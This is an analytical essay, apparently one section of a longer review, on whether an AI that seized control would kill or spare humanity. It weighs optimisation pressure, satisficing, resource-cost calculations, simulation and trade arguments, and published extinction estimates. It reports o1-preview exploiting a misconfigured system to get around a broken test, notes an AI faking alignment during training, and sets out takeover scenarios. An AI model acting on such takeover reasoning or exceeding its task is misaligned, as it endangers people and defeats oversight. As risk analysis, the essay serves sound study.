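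Values that usually agree can also conflict under hard optimisation. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Both might support the same hospitals and charities, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with happiness, while the second might prefer it empty. This supports Yudkowsky's point about extremes, but also Grace's point that the problem isn't unique to AI.

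The comparison with faces is also limited because producing a typical face is different from searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, which may not look like a face at all. An AI in control of the world would be doing something closer to that search if it looked for the best possible future by its own standards. It would be searching among futures unlike anything in its training.

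*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) maintains that existing work answers Grace's objections or that slightly different versions of the argument for AI risk avoid them. Her point about small errors still seems right, though limited in scope. Some small errors are harmless even under extreme optimisation, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce the harmful kind. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its developers' values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

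### Must an AI push that hard?

Grace also questions whether a goal-directed system would optimise so hard. Real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser. She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. An AI might likewise plan Walmart's strategy well without wanting to turn the planet into shops. Customers would have reason to prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success unpredictably.

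Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he describes a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the program it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to restart the program with an instruction to print the secret it was meant to steal. OpenAI had trained the model to notice errors and try other approaches because this helps with difficult questions. Yudkowsky argues that this training also made o1-preview persistent, and that companies wanting AI to cure cancer will keep making their models more persistent.

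The o1-preview example is good evidence of persistence within a task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later were far more persistent. The example is weaker evidence about what an AI would do after succeeding, because o1-preview printed the secret and stopped.

An AI that had taken over the world would already have shown that it could pursue something for a long time against opposition. Grace's household robot would never get that far. So her objection is a better reason to doubt that an AI would attempt a takeover than to expect restraint after one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI driven by a mixture of competing habits instead of a single goal could still plan, and so would still notice that power is useful. But an AI that notices this need not use every last resource.

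### An AI that wants only enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, instead of looking for the best. Whether this would remedy hard optimisation depends on what the AI counts as good enough.

Suppose an AI has taken over because it wants one factory to keep running for a century, and it thinks there is a one in a million chance that people will wreck the factory. If it cares only about making its chance of success as high as possible, it has a reason to kill everyone, provided that doing so wouldn't put the factory at greater risk. Bostrom's AI likewise keeps counting its 32 paperclips to make success more likely.

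If the AI requires only a 99.99 per cent chance of success, which it already has, it doesn't need to do anything about people. But killing them would also meet that standard, and the standard gives the AI no reason to prefer leaving them alone. Handing the job to an unrestrained AI, as in Arbital's example, would meet it as well.

A satisficer would reliably leave people alone if it had some other reason not to kill them, such as a slight preference for using less effort or for changing the world no more than necessary. Even an AI that wanted the highest possible chance of success would spare people if it valued their survival at more than a millionth of the value of the factory. Modest targets help because they leave so little to gain from killing people that a slight preference can outweigh it.

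Several competing goals can help in a similar way if each has diminishing returns. Suppose an AI spends a share x of all resources on paperclips and leaves a share y to people, and its score is √x + 0.001√y. Although it cares about people only a thousandth as much as about paperclips, it does best by leaving them about a millionth of everything, because the first resources spent on either goal raise its score the most. If returns didn't diminish and its score were x + 0.001y, it would leave them nothing.

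If one of the AI's desires is insatiable, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the AI will devote to it all the resources it doesn't need for the others. What happens to people then depends on whether any of those other desires involves them, and whether the AI sets aside resources for that desire before using up the rest.

### How little it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it would kill them even if it could get far more from the rest of the universe, because it could use the Sun and also burn the Earth's plants and animals for fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, and people would die without the AI attacking them. Like MIRI, he adds that people might build a rival AI, which would give the first one another reason to kill them.

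Yudkowsky has calculated how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it catches (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

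An AI that meant to spread through space would lose more by building slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the universe is expanding and some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. If the AI would lose access to everything at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a one-month delay would put about one part in 120 billion out of its reach. In a reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people.

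Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The shares in the table use two different totals.

| Way of sparing people | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Letting the Earth's usual sunlight through | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output |
| Supplying 8 billion bodies with 100 watts each | 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output |
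| Keeping the Earth habitable during expansion | Less than a billionth of all reachable resources |
| Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains | Perhaps a trillionth of all reachable resources |

The two sides mostly agree that an AI could spare humanity using only a small share of its resources. Soares's conclusion follows if the AI doesn't care about people at all, because even a tiny gain would then be reason enough to kill them. Christiano thinks complete indifference is unlikely. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other things. An AI with messy preferences that developed among people might easily care enough to give up a trillionth of its resources for them, though it might also want them dead.

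### How slight the kindness could be

A slight preference for keeping people alive can be enough to make an AI give up a tiny share of its resources, though it isn't always. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. Letting sunlight through to the Earth would mean giving up far less than one star, so this AI would do it.

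But suppose the AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. A billionth of that is a whole galaxy, which is worth 100 trillion points to this AI, or 12,500 times the penalty for killing everyone. Even a trillionth is 100 million stars, which still outweighs the penalty. So the AI would kill people to avoid the delay, even though it dislikes killing anyone and would lose only a tiny fraction of its stars by waiting.

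Christiano's comparison with human generosity works better for an AI whose desires have diminishing returns, as most people's do. Someone with a billion dollars gives up very little by spending one, but an AI that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first would give up a great deal by giving one away. So whether slight kindness would save people depends heavily on how the AI's other goals use resources, and we know little about that.

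Soares also doubts that a slightly kind AI would direct its kindness at us. He thinks an AI could well care a little about something resembling humans, and then build an improved version of it. People who wanted to preserve nature might likewise redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. He thinks making an AI care about actual people, even a tiny bit, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

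### Other reasons to kill or spare

Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of involving billions of deaths, mostly for reasons other than Soares's. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. Saving a few days would hardly matter to an AI that owned everything, but could decide the outcome of a war between equals. AIs in such a race might wreck the climate or seize the resources people live on. A relatively weak AI might also kill people to win control, or to carry out a threat it had made to get others to back down. Soares expected less of this because he thought a single AI was likely to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

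A very powerful AI would have little reason to kill people just to stop them from building a rival. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using about as much energy as that person's body does. A weaker AI couldn't rely on such guards, but it might still need human workers, and killing potential allies could make it harder to stay in control.

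An AI might also spare people because others could reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or who would treat it better if it had been merciful. It might also suspect that its victory was a test. Christiano suggests that someone could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a million chance of this, and that the reward would be worth 1 per cent of everything it could otherwise get. The expected gain from sparing people is then one part in 100 million of that total, ten times what the AI would lose if sparing them took a billionth of it.

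This argument works only if judges who reward mercy are more likely than judges who reward the opposite, and if the AI takes such remote possibilities seriously. Soares accepts that sale to aliens is plausible but says that the more exotic arguments for cooperation have looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined them.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from what others might offer it. The reader with the 1,000-point stars put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt also lists ways a small motive could fail. The AI might be in a hurry or in a race with other AIs, or it might never get round to keeping people alive, as large organisations often neglect easy tasks that nobody there considers important.

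Overall, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that, with smaller contributions from the fight for control and from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive.

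These estimates are guesses, and Greenblatt's have changed a lot. In the discussion under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later suggested 20 per cent. MIRI still expects extinction. None of the three thinks this disagreement should affect how hard people try to prevent a takeover.

The arguments that an AI would give up little by sparing people are more reassuring if the AI is so powerful that people can't affect its plans than if it has to fight them. Christiano's recent scenario, in which AI systems overthrow a government within about a year, is closer to the second case. A small motive to spare people would give them little protection if killing them noticeably improved the AI's chances of winning.

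### Living well without control

Survival could also take forms few people would welcome. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. An AI with a stronger concern for people might give them long, healthy and prosperous lives. It might also let them run their own towns, but never let them remove it or influence what it did with the rest of the universe.

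Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite Bales for the view that a takeover could be catastrophic without causing extinction, because people would lose control of their future and with it the capacity to flourish. This is most convincing if flourishing includes making decisions that matter. A person can be comfortable in a well-run prison and still lack something important. Christiano likewise objects to the end of human self-determination. In his reply to Soares, he said he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, as well as about whether people die.

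One can object that most people already have almost no influence over humanity's future. A farmer whose country is run from a distant capital might not notice if an AI replaced the government, and might be glad if it governed better. Grace's point about the range of human values also applies. If the AI wanted roughly what a decent person wants, it might govern better than many human governments do.

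People who have little power individually can still act together. They can vote, strike, emigrate or rebel, and colonies have fought for independence from rulers who built them railways and hospitals. An AI takeover, by definition, could not be reversed, so if people later found that the AI's idea of a good life differed from theirs, they could only hope that it would listen.

People's apparent satisfaction wouldn't show that the AI had treated them well either, because an AI that controlled education, news and medicine could change what they wanted. Greenblatt counts it as a death if an AI rewires someone's brain to make them approve of the AI. Gentler persuasion over several generations might produce the same approval without any single act that would count as killing.

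People who care mainly about comfort and safety could reasonably think that rule by a kind AI would not be a disaster. Their comfort and safety would still depend on the AI's goals not changing, and on those goals continuing to favour people as the AI found new uses for the Earth.
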